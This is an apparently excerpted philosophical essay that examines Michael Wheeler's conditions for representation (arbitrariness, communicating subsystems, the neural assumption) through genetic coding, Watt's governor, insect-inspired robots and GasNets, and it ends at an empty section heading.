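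Gallagher (2007), in a review of Mark Rowlands's book *Body Language*, doubts that the word "representation" is worth keeping for states like these. He argues that nothing presents the world again to a subject, and that by the time theorists have justified the word, they have already explained the action by the interaction of brain, body and environment. He also describes how error might work without representation. A mountain that looks climbable from a distance may turn out not to be. On the view he prefers, the mountain offered the climber a possibility of action from that distance and in that light, and the possibility disappeared as she came closer, so she did not begin with a false inner picture.

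Toto is a difficult case for this objection. Its stored records guide it to places its sonar cannot currently detect, and it is hard to explain why following them leads to the right place without saying that they correspond to landmarks along the way. Gallagher's doubt is more persuasive for brief states that steer a movement while its target is in view. For these, Wheeler has to show that calling the state a representation explains something a causal description would miss. Gallagher also suspects that the parts of the system influence one another too continuously during action for any part to count as reading another's messages.

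### The neural assumption

Besides strong instructionism, the argument against representation relied on the premise that representations, if there are any, are mainly in the brain. Wheeler keeps a version of this premise, which he calls the *neural assumption*. Under this assumption, if representations explain intelligent action, a theorist's sufficient conditions for being a representation must not count a factor outside the brain as one when it would be unreasonable, extravagant or unhelpful to the explanation to say that the factor contributes by representing. The assumption allows that some neural states may not represent and that some things outside the brain may.

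Wheeler's justification is largely methodological. It concerns what the concept of representation is for, and he does not claim to have discovered that representations are in the brain. He thinks the brain probably does something that is, for the most part, psychologically distinctive, and he expects the concept to help explain how. A concept that applied equally to neurons, tendons and gravity would not help with that.

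Wheeler (2003), in *Do genes code for traits?*, places a parallel constraint on accounts of genetic coding. In its strict form, it says that of all the factors that combine in development, only the genetic ones may turn out to be representational. Four years later he relaxed it to rule out only the factors that it would be unreasonable to treat as representations. The relaxed version allows bicoid, a protein that forms a gradient from the front to the back of a fruit fly's egg, to code for something, but still excludes temperature and gravity. Sahotra Sarkar would drop the constraint, at least for organisms whose cells have nuclei, because he thinks that no respectable concept of genetic information satisfies it. Wheeler concludes instead that a concept which violates the constraint is not respectable. Since both accept that the constraint conflicts with the concepts of genetic information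 Sarkar considers respectable, restating it cannot settle their disagreement.

### Vehicles outside the brain

Rowlands poses the same kind of challenge to the neural assumption. In *Body Language* (2006), he argues that some bodily movements are themselves representations. He calls these movements *deeds*. They are small adjustments that people make without deciding to, rather than gestures, and include the movements of a pianist's fingers or of a hand about to catch a ball. One of his examples comes from experiments that Alfred Yarbus published in 1967. Yarbus tracked people's eyes as they looked at a painting of a visitor's arrival, and found that the path of their gaze varied with the task. When he asked them to judge the ages of the people in the painting, for instance, they looked mostly at the faces.

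Rowlands argues that deeds have the features that make a state a representation. According to Gallagher's summary, deeds carry information about something else, have the function of tracking it, can misrepresent it, can occur when it is absent, and belong to a larger system of representations. Rowlands concludes that the vehicles of representation "do not stop at the skin".

Taken literally, the neural assumption rules out very little. It requires only that a good set of sufficient conditions not count something as a representation if it is unreasonable to call it one. Rowlands could accept this and add that it is reasonable to call deeds representations. But Wheeler also expects nearly all the representations involved in action to be inside the brain, and he says that a theory which regularly breaks the neural assumption is not good enough. Rowlands has given reasons to doubt that expectation,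 so Wheeler cannot use it as evidence that deeds do not represent without begging the question.

Gallagher has an independent objection. A hand can go through the motions of a catch with no ball in the air, but he thinks this is a different act and that the original movement cannot be separated from the ball it was tracking. Wheeler can't rely on this reply, because he denies that an action-oriented representation must be able to occur without its object.

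Wheeler allows that road signs and certain linguistic structures may count as representations outside the brain, and calls such cases "friendly interlopers". But road signs do not bring him much closer to Rowlands's position, because their meaning, unlike that of deeds, is derived from people. Wheeler also denies that everything cognitive is a representation, so a process of thought could extend into the body or the environment even if the parts outside the brain did not represent anything.

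The arbitrariness condition gives Wheeler a better reason to treat road signs and deeds differently. Wheeler calls a carrier of information arbitrary if another carrier of the same information could do its job. A round sign could direct a rider to Ghent as well as a square one, if riders knew how to read it. The position of the fingers in a catch may carry information about the ball's path, but a light on the wrist that carried the same information would not stop the ball. Gallagher thinks deeds satisfy the condition, but he takes "arbitrary" to mean something like improvised.

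## The arbitrariness condition, 2001 to 2007

Road signs meet the arbitrariness condition, but fingers used for catching do not. Wheeler made the condition a requirement on neural states in 2001, kept it in his 2005 book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, and by 2007 had a definition general enough for genes as well as brains. On this definition, an element of a system is arbitrary if the different elements that could do its job qualify because they can carry certain information, "when organized and exploited in the right way", and not because of non-informational physical properties such as shape or weight.

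### Holding a door and choosing a book

Applying the definition means asking which things could do a job and what those things have in common. Wheeler illustrates this with two jobs involving his office door. The first is just to hold it open. A large dictionary could do this, and so could a brick or a box of printer paper. A feather is too light, and a wardrobe would hold the door but block the doorway. The things that could do the job are, roughly, those heavy enough to stop the door and small enough to leave the doorway clear, regardless of any information they carry.

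The other job, choosing a book that will hold the door, is done by a state of Wheeler's brain. As he looks along the shelf, this state guides his hand to the dictionary rather than to a slim volume of poems. The neural states that could do this needn't be heavy. One person's brain might use a burst of firing in a few cells, and another's a pattern across thousands. These states share the capacity to carry the information that the book is heavy enough, in a brain wired to use it. Wheeler thinks it safe to say that such states represent the relevant features of the book.

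Whether something meets the arbitrariness condition depends on how it is being used. A brick could replace a dictionary that is holding a door open. If someone is using the dictionary to look up a word, a website could replace it but a brick could not. Whether a neural state is arbitrary therefore depends on which of its effects is being considered.

### Other meanings of "arbitrary"

Linguists usually call a word such as "burro" arbitrary because only convention ties its sound to its meaning. Neurons have no conventions, and if a brain state got its meaning from a convention, something in the brain would have to know and apply it, which would restart the regress of inner readers. Wheeler instead defines arbitrariness in terms of what could perform a given function.

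Godfrey-Smith, in *Information, Arbitrariness, and Selection* (2000), instead counts a cause as arbitrary if it could have had other effects on a system that responded to it differently. The plant hormone auxin is an example. Early in a flowering plant's life, the cell where auxin accumulates gives rise to the embryo, while its neighbour develops into a supporting structure. Stegmann (2009), in *DNA, Inference, and Information*, points out that auxin now switches certain genes on but could have evolved to switch them off, in which case the two cells would have swapped roles. Wheeler, by contrast, keeps the effect fixed and varies the element that produces it, so he would ask what else could have made this cell give rise to the embryo.

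The two questions often get the same answer. Wheeler admits that when a plant flowers in response to lengthening days, the connection is arbitrary in both senses, and he relies on his other condition to deny that the length of the day represents anything. Stegmann uses auxin as a counterexample to Sahotra Sarkar's claim that genes are the only causes of development with an arbitrary relation to what they produce. Sarkar tests for arbitrariness partly by asking whether a different pairing could have evolved, and auxin passes that test.

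Finally, "arbitrary" can mean that a thing could be made of many materials. Doorstops can be made of brick, iron or paper, but they all have to be heavy, so variety of material is not enough to meet Wheeler's condition. Sarkar's account also includes a "medium independence" condition. On Stegmann's reading, DNA meets it because someone could learn as much about a protein from the DNA sequence written on paper as from the DNA itself. But a cell couldn't use the written sequence, and Wheeler's condition concerns what could perform an element's function in the system, not what an observer could learn from it.

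### From one contrast to a general requirement

Wheeler uses the door and the book to argue that arbitrariness is necessary for representation. The argument, with its unstated steps filled in, is as follows.

1. The things that could hold the door open are those that are heavy enough and leave the doorway clear.
2. These are non-informational physical properties.
3. There is no place for talk of representation in explaining how something holds a door open.
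4. The neural states that could select a suitable book are those able, when suitably organised and used, to carry information such as that the book is heavy enough.
5. Those states represent features of the book.
6. Representation is present in one case and absent in the other because of this difference in what determines the set.
7. The same is true of every other job.
8. So nothing represents, in doing a job, unless it is arbitrary with respect to that job.

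The first five steps are close to Wheeler's own words. He leaves steps 6 and 7 implicit and says only that the contrast "suggests" his conclusion.

Step 6 is open to an objection that Wheeler does not discuss. The neural state is inside an agent, covaries with something outside it and helps to control behaviour, while the doorstop does none of this. Any of these differences might explain why only the neural state represents. A better comparison would keep these features the same, and the runner's heart rate comes close. It is an inner state that covaries with her speed and helps her to run. A mechanical pump could replace her heart if it moved enough blood. A small lamp in her chest that flashed at the rate of the old heartbeat would carry the same information about her speed, but her muscles would soon run out of oxygen. So the heart rate fails Wheeler's condition, and few people would call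 it a representation.

Two or three cases still cannot establish a claim about all representations. The best support for step 7 is a general point about explanation. If weight determines what can hold a door, mentioning what the object represents adds nothing to the explanation of why the door stays open. The same applies to any job where physical properties determine what can do it. This reasoning assumes, as Wheeler does, that a state counts as a representation only if calling it one helps to explain what it does. Someone who thinks a state could represent even if its content made no difference to anything would have no reason to accept step 7. Maps are a further problem for step 7, because a map's shape seems to be what makes it useful.

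### Words that sound like what they mean

In discussion, the philosopher Elliott Sober suggested the word "meow" to Wheeler as a counterexample. "Meow" sounds like the noise it stands for, so its sound does not seem arbitrary, yet it is certainly a representation. Wheeler replies that many different sounds can serve as the word. French and English speakers pronounce it differently, and all these sounds are acceptable because they carry roughly the information that this is the noise cats make. The range of acceptable sounds is limited, but Wheeler's definition does not require it to be infinite.

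This reply works for ordinary conversation. English speakers could have learnt to call the noise a "blick", and that word would have served just as well. But if someone says "meow" to a listener who knows no English, only sounds fairly like a cat's will work. A physical property then limits which sounds can serve, but only because the likeness makes the information available to this listener, and Wheeler's definition rules out only limits set by *non-informational* physical properties. Wheeler doesn't take his reply this far, but his definition allows a representation to resemble its object and still be arbitrary in his sense.

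### How a codon specifies an amino acid

Wheeler's model of a system that meets the condition is the machinery cells use to make proteins. Even critics of genetic coding tend to make an exception for this machinery. In *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) argues that the idea of coding helps to solve one problem in cell biology, but that attempts to give it a theoretical role elsewhere are probably mistaken.

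A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines what the protein does. Cells use 20 standard types of amino acid. To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA, a strand made from four kinds of nucleotide, abbreviated A, C, G and U. Pairs of nucleotides could distinguish only 4² = 16 amino acids, so distinguishing 20 takes groups of at least three. Cells use groups of three, called *codons*, of which there are 4³ = 64. Each codon either specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the message, as American Scientist's *Ode to the Code* (2004) explains.

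The codon GAU, for example, specifies aspartic acid. The messenger RNA moves one codon at a time through a ribosome, a large molecular machine surrounded by smaller molecules called transfer RNA. Each transfer RNA has a triplet at one end and carries an amino acid at the other. When GAU arrives, transfer RNAs drift in and out until one has a triplet that fits. G pairs with C and A with U, with some leeway at the third position. The ribosome then detaches the aspartic acid from the transfer RNA and adds it to the growing chain. The empty transfer RNA drifts away, and an enzyme later loads it with another aspartic acid.

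The triplet GAU never touches the aspartic acid it specifies. It causes aspartic acid to be added at this point in the chain, and GAC can do the same. UCA and AGU have no letter in common at any position, but both specify serine because the ribosome adds it when either one arrives. If the enzymes loaded the transfer RNAs differently, other triplets could specify serine too.

Codons also combine in long sequences, so protein synthesis plausibly has the kind of general scheme that Haugeland required of representations. Wheeler does not make this a condition, because he thinks such structure affects how powerful a system of representations is, not whether it is one.

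### Accident, selection or chemistry?

Biologists have called the genetic code a "frozen accident", Francis Crick's phrase. It was an accident if the first cells could just as well have matched codons to amino acids differently. There are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to assign 64 codons to 20 amino acids and a stop signal. The code froze because any later change would have altered a great many proteins, usually for the worse. A few changes have occurred, as in human mitochondria, where the codon UGA specifies the amino acid tryptophan instead of its usual "stop". Wheeler accepts Crick's description, saying that nothing in current biology suggests a convincing physical or chemical reason why the assignments could not have been different.

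Lean (2019), in *Chemical Arbitrariness and the Causal Role of Molecular Adapters*, reports that biologists now widely question whether the genetic code was an accident. One reason is that the code limits the damage from errors. If a mistake changes the third letter of GAU, the result is GAC, which still specifies aspartic acid, or GAA or GAG, which specify the chemically similar glutamic acid. Freeland, Knight and colleagues (2000), in *Early Fixation of an Optimal Genetic Code*, compared the standard code with theoretical alternatives, measuring the similarity of amino acids by their polarity, which affects how readily they mix with water. On this measure, the standard code limits the effects of errors better than most alternatives.

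If natural selection favoured the code for this reason, Crick's description is wrong, but Wheeler's condition is unaffected. Selection requires alternatives, so, as Lean observes, this explanation implies that other codes were chemically possible. Lean therefore distinguishes *functional* arbitrariness (no code would have worked better than another) from *chemical* arbitrariness (other codes were chemically possible).

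A more direct challenge is the proposal that some amino acids have a natural affinity for their codons. To test this in the laboratory, researchers select RNA strands that bind a particular amino acid from large random pools and check whether its codons appear at the binding sites. In *Guilt by association*, Knight and Landweber defend their analysis of such sites for the amino acid arginine. They also propose how the pairings could have survived while amino acids changed from helpers of RNA enzymes into the building blocks of proteins. They acknowledge that the evidence is controversial. If they are right, some of the assignments have a chemical reason, and Wheeler's statement about current biology is too strong. But an affinity that helped establish a pairing billions of years ago need not maintain it now. In a modern ribosome, the codon and the amino acid don't come into contact, and the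 transfer RNA determines the pairing.

Wheeler also thinks that biologists are wrong to ask whether the genetic code is arbitrary. If the mapping were not arbitrary, he says, there would be no pressure to regard it as a code at all. A counterexample is the physicist George Gamow's 1954 proposal, since shown to be wrong, that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped hollows in DNA. Gamow's mechanism would have failed Wheeler's test, because only a hollow of the right shape could have held a given amino acid, yet scientists discussed it as the "diamond code". Wheeler's best reply is that scientists at the time used "code" for any scheme that would derive one sequence from another, so the name did not imply that the hollows represented amino acids.

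### Does chemical fit determine the set?

Transfer RNA responds to GAU because the two fit together chemically, so it is hard to see why information, and not chemistry, should determine which triplets can do the job. Godfrey-Smith put a similar question to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who had argued that hormones carry information because their effects depend on how receptors interpret them, whereas an enzyme's structure directly determines what it does. Godfrey-Smith replied that a hormone also acts on its receptor through its physical structure, and asked why one should look further "downstream" with the hormone but not with the enzyme. His objection also applies to codons, although he was not writing about Wheeler.

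One reply, given in *The arbitrariness of the genetic code* (Stegmann, 2004), starts from a definition of chemical necessity. A relation between two molecules is chemically necessary for a result if the result requires that relation because of a principle of chemistry. For example, when a cell copies DNA into RNA, each new nucleotide has to fit the DNA nucleotide it pairs with because of how nucleotides bind. A codon must also have certain chemical properties to specify histidine, namely those of CAC or its synonym, but this requirement comes from the transfer RNAs that the cell happens to have rather than from a principle of chemistry.

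Lean argues that this reply is not enough. One can imagine a cell that copies DNA into RNA through intermediates like transfer RNA, so that an A in the DNA could specify any letter in the copy. Such a cell would be cumbersome, but it seems chemically possible. If so, the copying of DNA is arbitrary, and perhaps every other relation in biology is too.

The same difficulty arises for Wheeler's door example, although he does not discuss it. A feather could hold the door open if it rested on a sensitive switch that controlled an electric door-holder. If "organized and exploited in the right way" allows any rearrangement of the surroundings, then things that hold doors open don't have to be heavy, and a doorstop may count as arbitrary, as may everything else. If the phrase allows no rearrangement, then only GAU and GAC can bring aspartic acid to the ribosome, because of their chemical fit, and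 so the codons are not arbitrary.

Lean's own account suggests a solution. He argues that arbitrary relations depend on an *adapter*, a molecule that lies on the causal path between two otherwise uncorrelated things and links them. Transfer RNA is the adapter between codons and amino acids. If the transfer RNA that reads the codon GAU carried a different amino acid, GAU would specify that one instead, with no change to the codon or the ribosome. The doorstop has no adapter, because the door pushes against it directly. The feather works only after someone has installed an adapter. Wheeler could therefore say that his phrase allows changes to a mechanism's existing adapters but not the addition of new ones. In a brain, the connections between neurons could be the adapters, since learning can change which firing pattern triggers a given movement.

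This saves the condition but weakens it. Physical properties still help determine what can do the job, but only through a component that could have responded to different properties. It also makes arbitrariness common in living things. Lean discusses the biologist Jacques Monod's example of a repressor, a protein that attaches to the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* and keeps the genes for processing lactose switched off. When lactose binds to the repressor, the repressor changes shape and lets go of the DNA. Chemistry does not require lactose to control those genes, and a different repressor could have linked them to something else. Wheeler does not treat arbitrariness as sufficient for representation. If he did, he would have to accept that every molecular switch of this type involves a representation.

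### Does "information" already mean representation?

In his review of Wheeler's *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, Welchman (2008) sees "obvious problems of circularity" in defining a representational system using concepts like information and communication. He thinks Wheeler acknowledges these problems but doesn't solve them. Welchman is objecting to the requirement of communicating subsystems, but the objection also applies to arbitrariness, which Wheeler defines as depending on a capacity to carry information. If carrying information is already a way of representing, the definition presupposes what it is supposed to explain.

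Wheeler does not rule this out. He calls it a "moot point" whether something could carry information in a rich, semantic sense without being a representation. The safest reply is to use the probabilistic sense, in which GAU carries information about aspartic acid because that amino acid is much more likely to follow GAU than to follow a codon picked at random. This sense does not presuppose representation, and the condition still excludes some things. The comparison between the runner's heart and the flashing lamp, for instance, relied only on how well each tracked her speed.

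But the probabilistic sense leaves no room for error. Now and then an enzyme loads the wrong amino acid onto a transfer RNA, and the ribosome adds it to the chain when GAU arrives. In the probabilistic sense, this only makes GAU a slightly less reliable guide to what comes next. To count it as a mistake, Wheeler appeals to *causal role functions*, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A part's causal role function is what it contributes to something the whole system does. Wheeler quotes Paul Griffiths, who says that GAU has the causal role function of coding for aspartic acid if it has the effect of inserting aspartic acid in the organism in which it occurs. It has the corresponding evolutionary function only if it evolved because it had that effect in the organism's ancestors. Wheeler needs only the causal role function, so his account does not depend on natural selection.

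Causal roles may not be enough. When the wrong amino acid is inserted, that is the effect GAU has on that occasion. To call this a mistake, Wheeler has to say that GAU's function depends on what it usually does. But what an instruction usually causes is not always what it is for. In Godfrey-Smith's example, a customer who orders an extra-large pizza, knowing that it will make the delivery late, has not ordered a late delivery.

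The reply to Welchman also depends more on the word "exploited". Since information in the probabilistic sense is everywhere, Wheeler has to say what it takes for a system to exploit it. He says that one subsystem encodes information in a vehicle and another decodes it, which brings back the kind of language Welchman thought was circular.

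## The requirement of communicating subsystems, 2001 to 2008

A codon specifies an amino acid only because the cell has machinery that reads codons. Wheeler's other condition, *homuncularity*, concerns such machinery. The name comes from van Gelder's word for the organisation of the digital governor. On Wheeler's 2007 definition, a system is homuncular if one can usefully divide it into communicating subsystems, each with a well-defined subtask that contributes to what the whole system achieves. Information passes from a producer to a consumer further along the causal chain.

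In 2005 Wheeler also required the subsystems to form a hierarchy, and he kept this requirement in a 2008 reply to Gallagher. The 2007 version leaves it out, but he regards the difference as superficial, because a subsystem with a complicated subtask should always divide, in principle, into subsystems with simpler ones. The 2007 version is easier to apply to a cell, because a theorist can identify the part that makes messenger RNA and the part that reads it without first working out how each is organised inside.

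Wheeler thinks it is right to say that parts communicate when we can understand how they work together only by treating them as handling information. If we can understand this just by saying that they respond to shape, weight and so on, they do not communicate. The word "usefully" in the definition therefore makes whether a system is homuncular depend partly on which explanations of it succeed.

Wheeler says that arbitrariness and homuncularity arrive "arm in arm". He defines arbitrariness in terms of elements that carry information when a system exploits them "in the right way", and homuncularity specifies that way. For example, the only reason to group the triplets UCA and AGU is that the cell's machinery treats both as specifying serine. Wheeler infers that if arbitrariness is necessary for representation, homuncularity is too.

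On Wheeler's completed account, a state represents something if and only if it covaries systematically with that thing, is arbitrary with respect to its job, and passes between the subsystems of a homuncular system. Wheeler states the 2007 version for codes, so the covariation there is between a vehicle and what it helps to produce, such as a protein. For a perceptual state, the covariation would be between the vehicle and something in the world that affects it.

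### Why day length is not a message

Godfrey-Smith's example of a plant that flowers as the days get longer shows why Wheeler requires a producer. Day length covaries with flowering. Wheeler also accepts that day length seems arbitrary in his sense, since something else could have carried the content "start to flower" to the plant. Whatever in the plant responds to the change is a consumer. But nothing has put the information into day length. The days get longer because the Earth's axis is tilted, and they would do so even if there were no plants. Wheeler concludes that day length does not represent flowering.

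Wheeler does not require the producer and consumer to be in the same body. If one animal's calls affect how another develops, the caller is the producer, the hearer is the consumer, and the calls may count as representations, a consequence Wheeler does not find unreasonable.

The flowering plant also reveals a gap in his argument for homuncularity. If day length is arbitrary but has no producer, then an element can meet the arbitrariness condition without meeting the homuncularity condition, so showing that the first is necessary does not show that the second is. An arbitrary element may need a consumer to use it, but the definition of arbitrariness does not require a producer. The plant example is a better argument for requiring one, because without this requirement the account would count day length as a representation, which hardly anyone would accept.

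The conditions give a different result for signals inside the plant. In many plants, the leaves sense day length and send a protein to the growing tip, where it triggers flowering. The leaf is a plausible producer and the tip a plausible consumer, and a different protein could have triggered flowering if the tip had responded to that one instead. So the protein seems to meet all three conditions. Anyone who is sure that plants contain no representations will think the conditions are still too permissive.

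### Does DNA code for anything?

Wheeler set out to explain what makes genes special in development, but the producer requirement led him to conclude that genes do not code for anything. In protein synthesis, the consumer is the ribosomes and transfer RNA, and the producer is the machinery that copies DNA into RNA. In organisms whose cells have nuclei, the producer also includes the machinery for *splicing*, which cuts out the stretches of RNA that contribute nothing to the protein and joins the rest. Messenger RNA passes from producer to consumer, so on Wheeler's account it codes for proteins.

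DNA comes before the producer in this chain and has no producer of its own. Cells copy their DNA when they divide, but Wheeler says replication is not encoding. He also refuses to treat natural selection as the producer, because he thinks an element could code for a trait without having been selected for it.

Godfrey-Smith objects that once the cell's reading of the RNA is fixed, so is the reading of the DNA it came from. Wheeler replies with a comparison to vision. The pattern of light on a person's retina helps determine what she does next, but her brain adds information about her goals before she moves. The inner state that controls her hand may code for picking up a cup, but it would be odd to say that the light does. Wheeler thinks DNA, like the light, is a stimulus that the rest of the system responds to.

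The biologist John Maynard Smith had compared making RNA from DNA to a telegraphist converting a spoken message into Morse code. The dots and dashes mean what the words meant, so if making RNA is only a conversion of this kind, DNA means whatever RNA means. Wheeler answers that cells with nuclei do much more than convert. They can splice copies of the same stretch of DNA in different ways to make several proteins, and they can add, remove or replace individual letters.

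This is a good answer for human cells but not for bacteria. In bacteria, the RNA copy serves as messenger RNA without splicing, and ribosomes begin to read it before the copying is complete. Wheeler extends his conclusion to bacteria mainly to keep a single account for all organisms. But a bacterium makes RNA the same way it replicates DNA, by matching each letter of the DNA with a partner. If making RNA is encoding, then replication seems to be encoding too, and DNA has a producer. If neither is encoding, bacterial messenger RNA has no producer, and Wheeler has to deny that it codes for proteins. He could say that only the copying into RNA yields something a consumer can read, but the machinery that makes RNA has to read the DNA first.

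Stegmann gives another argument that bacterial DNA codes for proteins. He thinks that DNA carries step-by-step instructions for making RNA, as a recipe does for a dish, and that in bacteria the order of the steps is preserved through to the protein. Wheeler replies that a recipe contains instructions only because a cook wrote them down for someone else to follow. But this does not show that instructions in general need a producer, which is the point in dispute.

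The verdict on DNA counts against the producer requirement, though not decisively. Biologists constantly say that genes code for proteins, and a philosopher needs a strong reason to tell them they are wrong. Wheeler's strict constraint on accounts of genetic coding would have ruled out his own account, because it requires an account to imply that genes code for traits. His relaxed version rules out only unreasonable additions to the list of things that code, and messenger RNA is not an unreasonable addition.

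The requirement gives a more natural result for the nervous system. The light that falls on a frog's eye is not a representation, but the firing of the optic fibre may be one, because the retina produces it and the midbrain uses it. A philosopher could therefore keep the requirement for neural states and drop it for genes. But Wheeler presents the requirement as part of what representation is in general, and this would give up that claim.

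### Functions without natural selection

For a subsystem, having a subtask means having a function, and many philosophers think that functions come from natural selection. Wheeler avoids selection because he thinks it is neither necessary nor sufficient for coding. To show that it is not necessary, he uses genes that sit close together and so tend to be inherited together. Suppose that a gene for a thick coat is linked in this way to a gene for blue eyes, in animals for which a thick coat is an advantage but eye colour makes no difference. The gene for blue eyes spreads only because it is inherited with the other. Selection never favoured it for its effect on the eyes, but biologists would still say that it codes for blue eyes if they say that any gene codes for a trait.

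Wheeler borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Matteo Mameli to show that selection is not sufficient for coding. In it, all the members of a butterfly species are genetically identical. Each female remembers the taste of the plant on which she hatched and lays her eggs on the same kind. One female's memory fails and she lays her eggs on a new kind of plant, which happens to make her offspring bigger and fitter. They return to that kind of plant to lay their own eggs, and after some generations their descendants have replaced all the others. Natural selection has favoured hatching on the new plant without any genetic change. If selection were sufficient, the plant would code for large butterflies, which Wheeler finds absurd.

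He relies instead on causal-role functions, which an anatomist can study without asking how the parts evolved. An advantage over Millikan's view is that the tail slaps of the beavers that formed by chance could have a causal-role function, even though they had no ancestors.

Wheeler says that these functions also allow for error, because something can prevent a part from having its usual effect. This is plausible for states that direct action, such as the signals for grasping a beer glass. But a frog can snap at a bead without any such interference. The fibre fires, the midbrain responds and the tongue shoots out, just as they do for a fly. If the fibre's causal role is to direct the frog at small dark moving things, it has performed that role. To call the snap a mistake, Wheeler has to describe the role as directing the frog at *food*. A larger task, such as feeding the frog, might justify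 that description, but then what counts as an error depends on which task is chosen.

A part that has never worked raises another difficulty. Suppose a frog grows up with a fault in its midbrain and always turns left when a bug is on the right. On a theory based on selection, the frog's signals are wrong every time, because selection preserved such signals for the opposite effect. But in this frog, turning left is what the signals do. Wheeler could compare the frog with normal members of its species, but he would then need to explain why other frogs determine what this one's signals are for.

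### A robot modelled on a fly's eye

Wheeler's main example of a machine with action-oriented representations is a robot that Franceschini, Pichon and Blanes described in 1992. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) explains how the robot reaches a light without hitting obstacles. Its main visual system, inspired by the compound eye of a fly, is a layer of motion detectors. These respond only to movement, so the robot has to move to see what is in its way.

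The geometry is simple. If the robot moves in a straight line at speed *v*, a stationary object at distance *D*, in a direction at an angle φ from the robot's heading, shifts across its view at the rate

ω = (*v* sin φ)/*D*

in radians per second. At half a metre per second, an object one metre away and directly to the side shifts at about 29° per second, and an object two metres away at about 14°. So the motion carries information about how near things are. When *v* is zero, everything in the view is still and there is no such information.

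The robot travels in a series of short movements and works out a new heading for each. Its motion detectors use the visual shifts caused by the previous movement to build a temporary *snap map*, which records only the directions of obstacles relative to the robot. A separate visual system finds the direction of the light. The robot combines the two in a *motor map*, which gives the heading closest to the light that avoids every obstacle detected. Another subsystem turns this heading into movement. The robot never calculates the shape of an obstacle or its position in the room.

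The snap map meets all three of Wheeler's conditions. Its state varies with the directions of the obstacles. The robot's builders could have recorded those directions as voltages or as numbers in a memory, if they had adjusted the next stage to read them. The motion detectors produce the map, and the subsystem that builds the motor map consumes it. The motor map also has a producer and a consumer. Welchman complains that Wheeler works through only this one example of the kind in his 2005 book, and that it "is not much to go on" when Wheeler expects such representations to be so common.

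It is less clear why a simpler robot that Wheeler discusses does *not* represent. Barbara Webb built the robot to model how a female cricket finds a male by his song. The eardrum nearer the male vibrates more strongly, and the female turns to that side. Each ear connects to the motor system through a neuron whose activity fades at a rate matched to the rhythm of the male's song, so a song with the wrong rhythm has no effect on her movements. Wheeler observes that the cricket does not need to identify the song and then decide what to do, because the mechanism works only for that song.

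Wheeler says that this mechanism is "surely non-representational", but his conditions do not obviously support him. The activity of the two neurons varies with the position of the male. A different pattern of activity could have done the same job if the motor system had responded to it, and one could call the ears the producer and the motor system the consumer. The robots differ in that the fly robot combines information about obstacles with information about the light, while the cricket's neurons simply make it turn, but the conditions do not require a consumer to combine anything. To exclude the cricket, Wheeler would have to say that its ears and motor system are not separate subsystems with their own subtasks.

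### Two ways of dividing the governor

The same question about division arises for Watt's governor, whose spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. The angle of the arms varies at least roughly with the engine's speed, so the governor meets the covariation condition.

Bechtel's description suggests dividing the governor into two parts. On this division, the spindle and its hinged arms have the subtask of registering the engine's speed, and the linkage and valve have the subtask of adjusting the steam. The angle of the arms passes from the first part to the second, so the governor looks homuncular. On van Gelder's description, the governor has no such stages, so nothing passes between a producer and a consumer, and the angle is not a representation.

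The equations for the arms and the engine are coupled, but each still describes one part, so the coupling does not show that van Gelder's description is right. Each part does a stable job that an engineer can study on its own. If someone disconnected the linkage, the arms would still rise and fall with the engine's speed. If someone clamped the arms, the valve would stay where it was and the engine would keep running at a speed that varied with the load.

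But Wheeler's definition requires a *useful* division into parts that handle information. Here the arbitrariness condition helps more than homuncularity. The arms must push a linkage, so the balls must be heavy enough to overcome its friction. A lamp that flashed at a rate matching the engine's speed would carry the same information but could not close the valve. This suggests that the arms fail the arbitrariness condition, as the runner's heartbeat does.

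A small change in design would change the verdict. In some later governors, the arms move only a pilot valve, and oil under pressure moves the throttle. The force of the arms then matters much less, and a builder could more easily replace them with anything that adjusted the valve according to the engine's speed. The oil system is also a clearer consumer than Watt's linkage, because it has its own source of power and the arms only direct it. By Wheeler's conditions, such a governor comes closer to containing a representation than Watt's did, even though both keep the engine steady by the same principle.

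### When the parts have no fixed jobs

Wheeler (2001), in *Two threats to representation*, uses the homuncularity condition with arbitrariness to defend neural representation against the argument from causal spread. He then points out that the condition creates another problem, because a system will not meet it if what each component contributes depends heavily on the context and can change radically over time. This happens in what Clark calls *continuous reciprocal causation*, where many components affect one another at once through complex feedback loops.

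Wheeler's example is the GasNet, a type of artificial neural network that Phil Husbands and colleagues introduced in 1998. In most artificial networks, units affect each other only through fixed connections. A unit in a GasNet can also release a simulated gas, which spreads through the space around it and changes how nearby units respond to their inputs. Their activity can then cause the release of more gas. Husbands's group used artificial evolution to design GasNets that controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Many of the successful networks had very few units and connections, but their behaviour was highly complex. In some, groups of units oscillated with a period that depended on how the gas spread.

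Wheeler argues that such systems do not represent. As continuous reciprocal causation increases, it becomes harder to find parts that keep the same job and that an investigator can identify again later. A system without such parts has no modules, and so no communicating subsystems. It therefore lacks the homuncularity that Wheeler considers necessary for representation.

This argument applies only if the parts of a system both influence each other and change roles as the situation changes. Watt's governor and the engine affect each other continuously, but they don't meet the second condition because the arms always respond to speed and the valve always controls steam. It is also not enough for many neurons to carry a piece of information together, since another part of the brain can use the whole population as a single vehicle.

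The argument still has a gap, because modules can exist even if they are hard to find, just as a code is still a code when nobody can break it. Wheeler's definition partly closes this gap, since under it a system is homuncular only if dividing it into subsystems is useful. But if "useful" means useful to present-day scientists, then whether a brain represents could depend on how good their methods are. Wheeler has to claim that even an investigator with unlimited data would find no stable division, which is more plausible for some GasNets than for a whole brain.

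The evidence that Wheeler and his critics discuss is at most suggestive. Welchman cites Adrian Thompson's experiments, in which artificial evolution designed circuits on a silicon chip. The chip consisted of communicating units, but the evolved design bypassed them and exploited physical properties of the silicon that nobody had intended to use. Welchman infers that naturally evolved systems in general are less likely to be homuncular. One chip cannot show how nervous systems are organised, but it shows that evolution need not use modules even when they are available.

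The neuroscientist Walter Freeman observed that when an animal learns to respond to a new smell, its brain's patterns of activity for all other smells change too. Wheeler agrees with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that the brain Freeman describes is plausibly a case of continuous reciprocal causation. But the patterns may keep the same function. If the region that receives them adjusts at the same time, one part of the brain may still signal to another which smell is present, using a different code. Showing that homuncularity fails would require evidence that the patterns' function changes too.

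### Gallagher's six properties

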